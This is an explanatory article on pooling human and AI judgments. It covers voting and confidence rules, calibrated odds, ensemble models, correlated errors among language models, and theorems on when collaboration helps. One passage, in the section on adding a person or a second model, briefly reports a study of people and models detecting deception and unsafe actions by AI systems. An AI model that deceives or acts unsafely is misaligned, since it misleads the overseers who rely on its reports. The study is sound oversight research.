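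Most AI models output a probability, and a clinic chooses the threshold above which the AI flags a case. Lowering that threshold also finds more cancers, without involving anyone else, so a fair test of the "either" rule compares it with the AI alone at a threshold that produces as many false alarms as the rule does.

The AI's threshold also changes how readily the confirmation tree flags a case. At a threshold of 0 the AI flags every case, so a flag from either person is enough. At a threshold of 1 it flags none, so both people have to flag the case. Economists call the first arrangement a polyarchy and the second a hierarchy, after work by Sah and Stiglitz. For each of the six tasks, Berger and colleagues found at least one threshold at which the tree had more true positives and fewer false positives than the three-person majority. But the AI alone again offered better trade-offs than the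 tree.

### Following the more confident member

Confidence ratings break ties better than a coin flip. Suppose a manager and a model each give high confidence ratings to half the cases and low ratings to the rest, and each is right 90% of the time when confidence is high and 60% when it is low. Alone, each is right 75% of the time. If their ratings are unrelated, exactly one of them has high confidence in half of all cases, and following that one gives 90% accuracy in those cases. The pair's overall accuracy is then 82.5%. If they always have high confidence in the same cases, the pair's accuracy is still 75%.

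Taking the more confident person's answer works for pairs of people who never talk. *Does interaction matter?* describes an experiment in which observers judged images alone and rated their confidence. The experimenters afterwards paired observers of similar reliability and, on each trial, took the answer of the more confident one. These pairs did better than individuals. The experimenters had first rescaled everyone's ratings to the same average and spread, because one person's "fairly sure" can be another's "certain". Pairing a person with a model makes this problem worse, since the person's mark on a slider and the model's probability of 0.93 have no common scale.

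Confidence can also mislead. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it favored the wrong answer, and did worse than one person deciding alone.

### Multiplying calibrated odds

If both members are calibrated, their answers can yield a combined probability. Convert each probability into odds, so that 80% becomes 0.8/0.2 = 4, and then calculate

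combined odds = (person's odds × model's odds) / base-rate odds

Suppose half of the skin lesions at a clinic are malignant, so the base-rate odds are 1. A dermatologist puts the chance that one lesion is malignant at 70%, and a model puts it at 80%. Multiplying their odds gives 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, or a 90% chance. If the model's figure is 20% instead, the combined odds are 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, or 37%, which favors the more confident member's judgment that the lesion is benign.

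Dividing by the base rate matters when the condition is rare, because both members' probabilities already account for the rarity. If only 10% of lesions are malignant and the two probabilities are 30% and 40%, the combined figure is 72%. Both probabilities are below 50%, but each member has found evidence that makes malignancy much more likely than usual.

A person's yes-or-no answer can still be combined with a model's probability. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) does this using a table of how often people give each answer when each answer is true. Suppose the dermatologist flags 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, and the model puts the chance of malignancy at 70%. If the dermatologist answers "benign", the odds of malignancy fall from 2.33 to 2.33 × (0.2/0.9) = 0.52, or a probability of 34%, and the diagnosis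 changes to benign. If the dermatologist answers "malignant", the probability rises to 95%. The two-vote result therefore no longer applies when at least one member gives confidence ratings.

Both calculations assume independence when they multiply. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the person's answer must be independent of the model's output once the true answer is fixed. This condition allows the dermatologist and the model to agree because both are right, but not because both noticed the same irregular border. If they did, multiplying counts the border twice and makes the result overconfident. In the extreme case where the dermatologist has no information beyond what the model has already used, the correct result of combining the dermatologist's 70% with the model's 80% is 80%.

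A better model can make the combination worse. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if a model already extracts all the information in an image, multiplying in the answer of an informative person who sees only that image gives the wrong probabilities. They also combined real people's labels for noisy photographs with the output of a network whose confidence they had adjusted to different levels of calibration. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. It did in a simulation where the person knew only a patient's age and sex and the location of a skin lesion, and the model had only the picture.

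The practical fix is to check the combined probabilities against past outcomes and correct them. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the noisiest photographs was 6.5 points for the recalibrated GoogLeNet network and 8.0 points after adding a person's answer. Recalibrating the combination cut the gap to 3.4 points. On the clearest photographs, adding the person's answer improved calibration even without recalibrating the combination. Several impossibility theorems show that combining calibrated members still does not guarantee a gain.

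### A Bayesian model that estimates the overlap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimate how far the person's and the AI's judgments overlap instead of assuming they are independent. In their model, the person and the AI each have a score for every possible label of an image. The true label tends to get a higher score, and a correlation, ρ, describes how closely the two members' scores vary together. The AI outputs its scores as probabilities, but the researchers have to infer the person's scores from the label the person chose and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Images with known labels are enough to estimate ρ and the model's other quantities, and the model then calculates the most probable label for a new image. When ρ is higher, agreement between the person and the AI is weaker evidence that their label is correct.

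In the experiment, 145 people made 28,997 judgments, sorting photographs into 16 categories such as chair, bear and bicycle. Each of the 1,200 photographs appeared at four levels of visual noise. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs after varying amounts of extra training on noisy images. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

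The researchers also removed parts of the information from the combination to see what each contributed. The accuracies are averages over pairs of one person and one network.

| Information available to the rule | Least noisy images | Noisiest images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and the network's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
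| Labels and both members' confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, plus each member's typical confusions | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Confidence mattered most when the images were hard. The network's ratings helped more than the person's, probably because a network gives a probability for all 16 labels while a person rates only the one they chose.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a different comparison from the usual one. They ask whether a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This is the right test for someone who already has one network and wonders whether to add a person or another network. The answer depends on the accuracy gap and on ρ. Let d_H and d_M measure how far each member's score for the true label stands above its scores for wrong labels, in units of that member's noise. The strength of the pair is then

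d² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

and its accuracy rises with d. For two equally good members this simplifies to 2d_M²/(1 + ρ), so a high correlation makes a second network less useful. If ρ equals the weaker member's d divided by the stronger's, the weaker member adds nothing. That matches the point at which the best weight in an average of two numerical estimates falls to zero.

With correlations close to those in the experiment (0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks), the formula implies that a weaker person is a better addition to a network than a second network only if d_H is at least 72% of d_M. A weaker network is a better addition to a person than a second person only if d_M is at least 79% of d_H. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, these thresholds would fall to 41% and 48%. Consistent with this pattern,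 weaker networks in the experiment could be better partners for a person than another person was, but AlexNet, the least accurate of the five, sometimes wasn't.

### Fitting the weights by regression

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do much the same thing with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For a choice between options A and B, their method works as follows.

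1. The person and the AI each choose an option and give a confidence rating.
2. Each answer becomes a signed number, x. Its size is the confidence rating, and its sign is positive for A and negative for B.
3. Past cases with known answers determine the weights in the formula: log-odds that A is right = β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M.
4. For a new case, the ensemble chooses A if the result is positive and B if it is negative.

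The weights put the two confidence scales into common units and reduce the influence of a member who is inaccurate or whose confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. If both ratings were calibrated log-odds from independent members, each weight would be 1 and the formula would multiply the odds. If the members' judgments overlap, lower weights can correct for double counting. For example, answers of 70% and 80% combine to 90% when both weights are 1, but to 83% when both are 0.7.

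The researchers first tried the method on Steyvers and colleagues' photographs. On the noisiest ones, where most networks were more accurate than people, adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. Teams with a person did just as well when the researchers set every confidence rating to 1, so the improvement did not depend on confidence. This is hard to reconcile with Steyvers and colleagues' analysis, in which confidence added almost nine points. The results may differ partly because the two methods use the networks' probabilities differently.

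Their other test was BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience results. Each question pairs an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version whose findings have been altered, and the task is to pick the original. The researchers used 100 questions whose altered versions were written by GPT-4. For the human answers, 171 neuroscientists each saw three questions and rated their confidence on a slider, which gave 503 judgments after exclusions. The AI members were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. A language model can be used to score how predictable a text is, so the researchers took the more predictable abstract as the model's answer and the difference between the two scores as its confidence.

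The neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time, and all three Llama models did better. But adding a neuroscientist improved every team, whether it contained one, two or three of the models. The researchers tested this by predicting the answer to each question with weights fitted only to the other 99. Without confidence ratings, teams with a person no longer consistently beat AI-only teams. The person helped here by being more confident when they were more likely to be right. The regression also did better than the Bayesian model, and it ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

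The evidence is weaker than "every team" suggests, because the seven AI teams draw on the same three models and answer the same 100 questions. Their results are closer to one result than to seven. With 503 judgments, each accuracy also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The choice of models and questions also favoured teamwork. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models on BrainBench, because a far superior partner leaves a person little to add, and they used the questions on which the gap between people and AI was smaller. Llama 2 is now more than three years old, and the image networks date from the 2010s. The researchers expect that the benefit of adding a person could shrink as language models improve.

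The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when they rated their confidence as low, 67% when moderate and 82% when high. If a neuroscientist and a model make independent errors and are both calibrated, even a highly confident neuroscientist should overturn the model's answer only when the model is less than 82% sure of it. As models become justifiably surer than that on more questions, the neuroscientist will have fewer answers to change.

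## Why people and AI models make different mistakes

Pooling human and AI decisions helps only to the extent that their errors differ. According to Choudhary and colleagues, a person and an AI model may make different errors because they have different information or because they process the same information in different ways.

### Different information and different processing

A manager who has interviewed a candidate will make different mistakes from a model that has only the résumé, even if the two reason identically. Choudhary and colleagues contrast the manager's private information with codified data, such as the résumé, which both can use. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* similarly distinguishes the "big data" that AI uses from the "thick", often narrative, data that people use.

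A person and a model can also disagree about the same résumé. The person interprets it using past experience, while the model's interpretation depends on its architecture, its training and the error measure it was trained to minimise.

Differences in how a person and a model process information tend to shrink as both improve, because if both made perfect use of the same information, they would give the same answer. A study by David Dobolyi and others, described in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), hints at this. It compared six face-recognition systems with people's judgments. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard test of face recognition, and those with the highest scores tended to agree most with the algorithms. Some of that agreement comes from both being right, so it doesn't measure how often they make the same mistakes. But it suggests that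 the most accurate person available may not be the most useful partner for a model. Differences that come from information only the person or only the model has can persist however well both reason.

### The argument for mixed ensembles

Choudhary and colleagues' first proposition, on when mixed ensembles are likely to beat all-human and all-AI ones, rests on four premises:

1. An ensemble is likely to beat its best member only if every member does better than chance and the members err in different ways.
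2. People and AI models can both use codified data.
3. With enough codified data and computing power, there is a neural network that predicts from those data at least as well as any person could.
4. People sometimes have private information that bears on the outcome.

Three cases follow, depending on which kinds of data are adequate. "Adequate" means enough for a member to do better than chance.

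| Codified data | Private information | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Adequate | People only | Forecasting sales of a new product |
| Adequate | Inadequate | AI only | Dynamic pricing |
| Adequate | Adequate | People and AI together | Recruitment |

The model's forecasts for a new product are only guesses, so they add nothing useful to people's forecasts. In dynamic pricing, people have no information that the best network couldn't also use. Recruitment is the only one of these cases in which each side contributes something the other lacks.

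### Weak points in the premises

The third premise comes from the universal approximation theorems. Roughly, under these theorems, some neural network can match any continuous function to any desired precision. They don't guarantee that training will find that network, or that a firm's records are enough to identify it. Many networks could fit a firm's 300 past hires equally well and still make different predictions about the next applicant. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good network is laborious, and that a person who reads the same data differently might improve on an imperfect network. People could therefore be useful in dynamic pricing even without private information, though Choudhary and colleagues expect better tools for tuning networks to reduce this advantage.

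The definition of "adequate" is too weak to support the conclusions based on it. Data that let a model do slightly better than chance don't make a skilled person redundant, so recommending AI alone for dynamic pricing requires data that are much more than "adequate". Doing better than chance isn't enough to justify including a member in a mixed ensemble either. As the formula for the best weights showed, a person who is much less accurate than the model should get a positive weight only if their errors are weakly correlated with the model's.

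Choudhary and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen independent voters, each right 70% of the time, would have been right 95% of the time by majority vote.

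A person whose judgments are no better than chance can still improve a pooled decision if those judgments help to predict the outcome once the model's prediction is known. Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into a high-risk group, in which 80 of 100 are ill, and a low-risk group, in which 20 of 100 are. In the high-risk group, a doctor flags 40 of the 80 ill patients and 5 of the 20 healthy ones. In the low-risk group, the doctor flags 15 of the 20 ill patients and 50 of the 80 healthy ones. Overall, the doctor flags 55% of the ill and 55% of the healthy, which is no better than tossing a coin. But within the high-risk group, 89% of flagged patients are ill, compared with 73% of the others, and in the low-risk group the figures are 23% and 14%.

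The fourth premise is becoming less true. Models that process text, images and speech can now use a recording of an interview, including the candidate's body language and facial expressions, and language models are best at reading the kind of "thick" narrative data in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*. Choudhary and colleagues accept in a note that if an AI had all the data that people have, there would be no technical reason not to automate the task. Their argument therefore implies that each new kind of input AI can use leaves fewer tasks where a mixed ensemble is useful.

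People will still have some information that AI models lack, partly because of privacy rules. A firm may also have no past recordings linked to later job performance, which it would need to check which cues matter. Other information exists only because a person thought to ask a question.

### Testing whether a person adds anything

Comparing a person's accuracy with a model's doesn't show whether the person adds information. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) imagine an outcome that depends on two quantities, X and U. An algorithm sees only X and uses it well. One expert knows only whether X and U are each positive or negative, and a second expert knows only whether X is. Both experts can be much less accurate than the algorithm, but the first expert's predictions still contain information about U.

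Their test looks for this kind of information by comparing cases that the available data cannot tell apart:

1. Pair up cases with identical recorded features.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. If the expert's real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the expert was using something that the features don't capture.

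The study applied this method to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. A decision counted as correct if the physician admitted a patient who later had an adverse outcome (urgent treatment, death within 30 days or readmission) or discharged one who did not.

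| Decision rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were less accurate than simple cut-offs on the score, partly because they were reluctant to send home anyone at risk. But they could distinguish between patients whom the score could not tell apart. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the physicians' decisions for the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. The probability of doing this well by luck was below 1 in 1,000. The physicians may have considered whether patients took blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and which the score leaves out.

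This is strong evidence that the physicians had extra information, but that information affected few decisions. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions would not have changed the number of errors, because both patients had the same outcome or the same decision. Compared with random swapping, the physicians' information prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2% of patients. A risk rating from each physician might have revealed more than a yes-or-no decision, since the physicians admitted 86% of patients. The test also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, but admission could lead to urgent treatment, which counted as an adverse outcome. A different specialist usually decided on that treatment, though.

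A second method is to add the person's judgment to a regression that already contains the model's prediction:

outcome = a + b × (model's prediction) + c × (person's judgment)

The person adds something if c differs from zero and the formula predicts new cases better with the person's judgment than without it. But the person can also get credit for correcting a badly scaled model. If actual risk climbs steeply at the top of the model's scale and a straight line misses this, the person's judgment may help only because it follows the curve. Recalibrating the model first, or comparing cases with the same score, avoids this problem.

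Identical cases are rare when the data are images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that no available model can usefully tell apart. Formally, a set of cases is indistinguishable if, for every model f in a chosen class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the set, where X is the model's input, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. They then regress the outcome on the person's judgment, Ŷ, within each set. With outcomes and judgments on a scale from 0 to 1, this beats the mean squared error of every model in the class by at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Where the judgment has no linear relation to the outcome, its coefficient is zero and it drops out of the formula.

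One study tested eight leading image models and three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But in the 148 cases (29.6%) where all eight models answered "collapsed", the radiologists were better than the models at telling healthy patients from those with a collapsed lung. The first radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this group and caught 84.0% of the collapsed lungs.

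The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist therefore cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 collapsed lungs. That radiologist was right about 107 patients and the models were right about 106, so handing these cases to the radiologist would have gained one correct answer. The radiologist's opinion is more useful for estimating the probability of a collapsed lung, which rises from 72% to 79% if the radiologist sees one and falls to 49% if not.

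The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients. This is evidence that people can be useful without such information, at least alongside these eight models. However, the study took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, which may have favoured human readers.

In a second task, people and algorithms judged from a photograph whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of human judges 67.3%, but people's answers still helped to predict the outcome among photographs that the algorithm scored alike. The algorithm used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, while the human judges saw the whole picture. A model that processes images directly might provide much of the information that people added.

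A later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), argues that human judgment should be compared with the best algorithm a firm could feasibly deploy. A person who improves on a nine-item score may add nothing to a model that uses the whole medical record.

### How much the extra information is worth

Accurate information doesn't always change a decision. Suppose a model gives 100 applicants the same 60% chance of success, so the firm hires them all and makes the right choice for about 60 of them. If a manager can split them into 50 with an 80% chance and 50 with a 40% chance, the firm hires only the first group and makes the right choice for about 70. If the manager can only split them into groups with 65% and 55% chances, the firm still hires everyone, so the manager's information doesn't improve the result.

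Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turn this idea into a general measure. Let R(D) be the expected payoff to an ideal decision-maker who sees only one member's decisions, D, and let V be another member's judgment. The value that V adds is

R(D and V) − R(D)

The value that V adds to D is estimated by training one predictor on D alone and another on both, choosing the best action under each, and comparing the payoffs. Swapping the roles shows what the first member adds to the second. The result is an upper limit on what a combination could gain, since real decision-makers rarely use information perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks measure the value of an AI's signal on its own, which is usually the wrong quantity for judging an AI assistant.

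Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays. They used blood tests related to heart problems as the outcome, so that radiologists weren't judged against other radiologists. The radiologists' written reports and each of the five image models provided information that the other lacked. In deepfake detection, an AI model's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's decisions carried about 15%. Some of the people's information may duplicate the model's, so the 15% doesn't measure how much they would add to the AI.

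### How far AI models share their errors

AI models often make the same mistakes, so a firm may not get all the diversity it needs by buying several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both models were wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same answer, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

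In one simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

Newer studies mostly point the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

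n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It compares this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Part of the 0.77 also reflects the questions rather than the models, because errors on yes-or-no forecasts include surprises that nobody could have predicted. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 when models estimated quantities, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. None of 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than the best team made up of copies of one model.

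Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Voting, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, would get those 17 problems wrong.

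Choosing a second model from a different company reduces shared errors only a little. On one hard benchmark, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.40 between models from the same family and 0.38 between models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model shared more errors with a Gemma model than with a smaller Qwen model.

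Choosing models by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best forecasting ensembles combined accurate models whose predictions were less alike, and that Grok 4 made an unusually large contribution for this reason. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than others of similar capability on all ten benchmarks, but the difference was only 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

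### Adding a person or another model

People's errors also overlap with those of AI models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, reports positive correlations between the errors of human and language-model forecasts. A firm that already has one model therefore needs to know whether a person's errors would overlap with that model's less than a second model's would.

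Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI models on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer from groups of three. The error correlation between these groups and a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A selector that always chose the right answer when either member of a pair had it would score 78% to 79% with people and one model, and 74.9% with the two models. The selection rules they tested achieved little of the possible improvement. They had also chosen tasks on which models scored below 70% in screening, so people could contribute more than they would have on easier tasks.

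A person can therefore be less accurate than a second AI model and still be the better addition, as in Steyvers and colleagues' model of image labelling. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about forecasters. The formula for the midpoint of two unbiased estimates shows how much less accurate the person can be, with Shi and colleagues' correlations as a rough guide. Suppose a firm's model has a typical error of 10. Averaging it with an equally accurate second model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, reduces the error to 8.9. Averaging it with a person, at a correlation of 0.4, gives the same result if the person's typical error is 11.4. If the correlation between the two models were 0.8, the person could have a typical error of 12.6 and still do as well as the second model.

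More accurate AI models share more of their errors, which makes adding a second model less useful, but they also outperform people by a wider margin, which makes adding a person less useful. Suppose both models' typical errors fell to 5 while the person's stayed at 11.4. If the person's errors had a correlation of 0.4 with the model's, the best mix would give the person a weight of about 2% and would be barely more accurate than the model alone. Adding a second model would still reduce the typical error to 4.7, even if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8. Adding the person would beat that only if their errors were almost unrelated to the model's, which is most plausible when the person has substantial private information. With a correlation of zero, the best mix of person and model would have a typical error of 4.6.

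## What can be guaranteed when the AI's accuracy is unknown

The worked examples so far assumed that a firm knows how accurate its AI model is and how closely the model's errors follow a person's. With a new model or a new kind of task, it usually knows neither. This raises the questions of whether any aggregation rule would beat both members and whether the firm can pick that rule before it learns how the cases turn out.

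### With a joint record

A joint record lists the person's answer, the model's answer and what happened in many past cases. A long enough record makes it easy to find a good rule, which is to choose, for each combination of answers, the outcome that has most often followed it. This rule can't be less accurate than the person or the model alone, because always copying one of them is among the possible rules. The same holds for numerical estimates, where the best weights can be calculated from the known variances and correlations of the errors.

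But a joint record can't restore information that an answer leaves out. Nalisnick and colleagues consider combining a model's probability with a person's bare answer, such as "malignant", which doesn't show whether the person was 55% or 95% sure. They prove that the best possible combination stays calibrated for the groups of cases that the model tells apart, but generally not for the groups that the person tells apart.

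### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask what a rule can promise without a joint record. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Every case has a yes-or-no outcome.
- Each member reports a calibrated probability, and alone would answer yes if it is above 50%.
- The rule is a fixed function of those probabilities and returns yes or no.
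- The score is the share of cases answered correctly.

They call a rule reliable if, for every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member. This is a much lower standard than complementarity. But the theorem shows that a reliable rule must always give the same member's answer, whatever the others report, as long as every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. (If that member reports exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same fixed answer.)

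For example, suppose a manager and a model each estimate every candidate's chance of success as either 80% or 30%. Firms A and B see the same forecasts with the same frequency, but their candidates' outcomes differ.

| Manager's forecast | Model's forecast | Candidates | Successes at firm A | Successes at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| 80% | 30% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 30% | 80% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
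| 30% | 30% | 45 | 15 | 10 |

The manager and the model are both calibrated at each firm. Of the 50 candidates each rates at 80%, 40 succeed, and of the 50 each rates at 30%, 15 succeed. Alone, each is right about 75 of the 100 candidates. When they disagree, their average forecast is 55%, so a firm that averages will hire the candidate. At firm B, averaging is right about 80 candidates. At firm A, all ten disputed candidates fail, so averaging is right about only 70, which is worse than either the manager or the model alone.

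Both firms would also hire all ten if they followed the more confident member or multiplied the odds. Rejecting disputed candidates would work at firm A but fail at firm B. The two firms can't be told apart by their forecasts, so no rule based only on forecasts can work at both. The one exception is always following the same member, which scores 75 at each firm.

The underlying problem is that a calibrated probability may stop being calibrated once the other member's forecast is known. At firm A, when the manager forecasts an 80% chance of success, the actual chance is 89% if the model agrees and zero if it doesn't.

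Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing unfavourable cases for any rule that sometimes overrules the manager and sometimes overrules the model. They start with a pair of forecasts for which the rule overrules the manager, and build a set of cases in which the rule is wrong whenever that pair comes up. They choose the remaining cases so that both the manager and the model stay calibrated. On this set, the rule does worse than the manager and no better than the model. They then build a matching set for a pair for which the rule overrules the model. On an equal mixture of the two sets, the rule does worse than both the manager and the model.

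### The safe exception, and how far the theorem reaches

The theorem allows one kind of collaboration, in which one member makes all the decisions and the other overrides only when completely certain. If a calibrated model gives a probability of 100%, the answer is yes whatever the manager thinks.

The model has to be certain, because even an almost certain model can be wrong every time it overrides the manager. Suppose it gives 100 candidates a 95% chance of success and 95 of them succeed. If the manager would have rejected only the five who fail, every override would be a mistake. A firm also can't easily verify that a model's certainty is justified. A model that was right in all 300 of its "certain" cases could still be wrong about 1% of the time. The exception therefore suits obvious slips, such as an impossible date in a record, better than difficult judgments.

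The theorem shows that, in the worst case, averaging can be less accurate than the worse member, but not that this happens often. It also does not cover rules that use chance. Tossing a coin to decide whose answer to use is never less accurate than the worse member or more accurate than the better one. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, note that some worst-case analyses of pooling lead to much the same advice, to rely on one expert chosen at random.

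Averaging is always reliable if members are scored by the squared error of their probabilities, for the same reason that the midpoint of two estimates is never worse than the average member. At both firms in the example, the averaged probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.179, compared with 0.185 for each member. So at firm A, averaging produces better probabilities but worse hiring decisions. For a candidate who fails, a forecast of 55% has a smaller error than one of 80%, but the firm still hires the candidate.

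### A guarantee based on how errors are related

Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods of pooling rely either on independence between members or on data about how they behave together. Byun and Wilder, in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine what a decision-maker can do with only part of that information. Let θ be the true value of some quantity, measured from its average. The person and the AI each receive a noisy signal of it:

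H = λ_H·θ + ε_H

A = λ_A·θ + ε_A

The true value and the two noise terms follow normal distributions, and the noise terms may be correlated. H is scaled so that it is the best forecast from the person's information alone. The decision-maker knows how accurate the person is and how closely the AI's signal follows the person's, but not how closely the AI's signal follows the true value. A scientist might be in this position, because asking a language model to predict hundreds of experiments takes little effort, but checking each prediction means running the experiment.

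The useful part of the AI's signal is the residual, which is what remains after removing everything that the person's signal could have predicted:

r = A − [Cov(H, A) / Var(H)]·H

The combined forecast is H + b·r, where the decision-maker chooses the weight b in advance. Byun and Wilder show that some positive b reduces the mean squared error, however accurate the AI turns out to be, if the covariance between the AI's signal and the truth is at least some positive number δ and the errors of the person and the AI are not positively correlated.

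If the errors may be positively correlated, let γ be the largest possible covariance between H and A once θ is fixed. A safe positive weight then exists if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

The guarantee therefore tolerates more shared error when the AI is more accurate or the person is less so.

This condition has a simpler equivalent. Because the decision-maker already knows the covariance between H and A, some algebra reduces the inequality to δ > Cov(H, A). In terms of correlations, this means

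lowest plausible correlation of AI with truth > (correlation of AI with person) × (correlation of person with truth)

The right-hand side is the correlation the AI would have with the truth if it just copied the person's forecast and added noise. The decision-maker has to be sure the AI's actual correlation is higher than this.

Suppose the person's forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth and 0.6 with the AI's forecasts. Giving the AI positive weight then reduces the error only if the AI's correlation with the truth is above 0.42. If the outcome has a variance of 100, the person's mean squared error is 51. A decision-maker who is sure only that the AI's correlation with the truth is at least 0.4 cannot give the AI any positive weight without risking a larger error. One who is sure that it is at least 0.5 can choose a weight that guarantees an error of 50 or less. If the correlation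 turns out to be 0.7, that weight reduces the error to 45, compared with the 39 that was possible had the correlation been known.

The assumption that the person's and the AI's errors are not positively correlated is a strong one, because it in effect presupposes that the AI is good. Under this assumption, the two can agree only because both are correlated with the truth. In the example, the person's correlation with the truth is 0.7 and the AI's correlation with the person is 0.6, so the AI's correlation with the truth would have to be at least 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. That would make the AI more accurate than the person.

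Byun and Wilder prove a similar guarantee for yes-or-no investment decisions. Their rule overrides the person only when even a pessimistic estimate favours overriding. This guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the normal distributions and the known relationship between the two signals rule out cases like those at firm A. In a simulation of numerical forecasts with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's signal was noisier than the AI's.

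### Tests on real forecasts

Byun and Wilder tested whether real forecasts meet these conditions by comparing people with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since outperformed. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, the errors of GPT-5 and expert human forecasters had a correlation of 0.963. When the task was to predict effect sizes in 43 survey experiments, the errors of GPT-5-mini and people had a correlation of 0.216.

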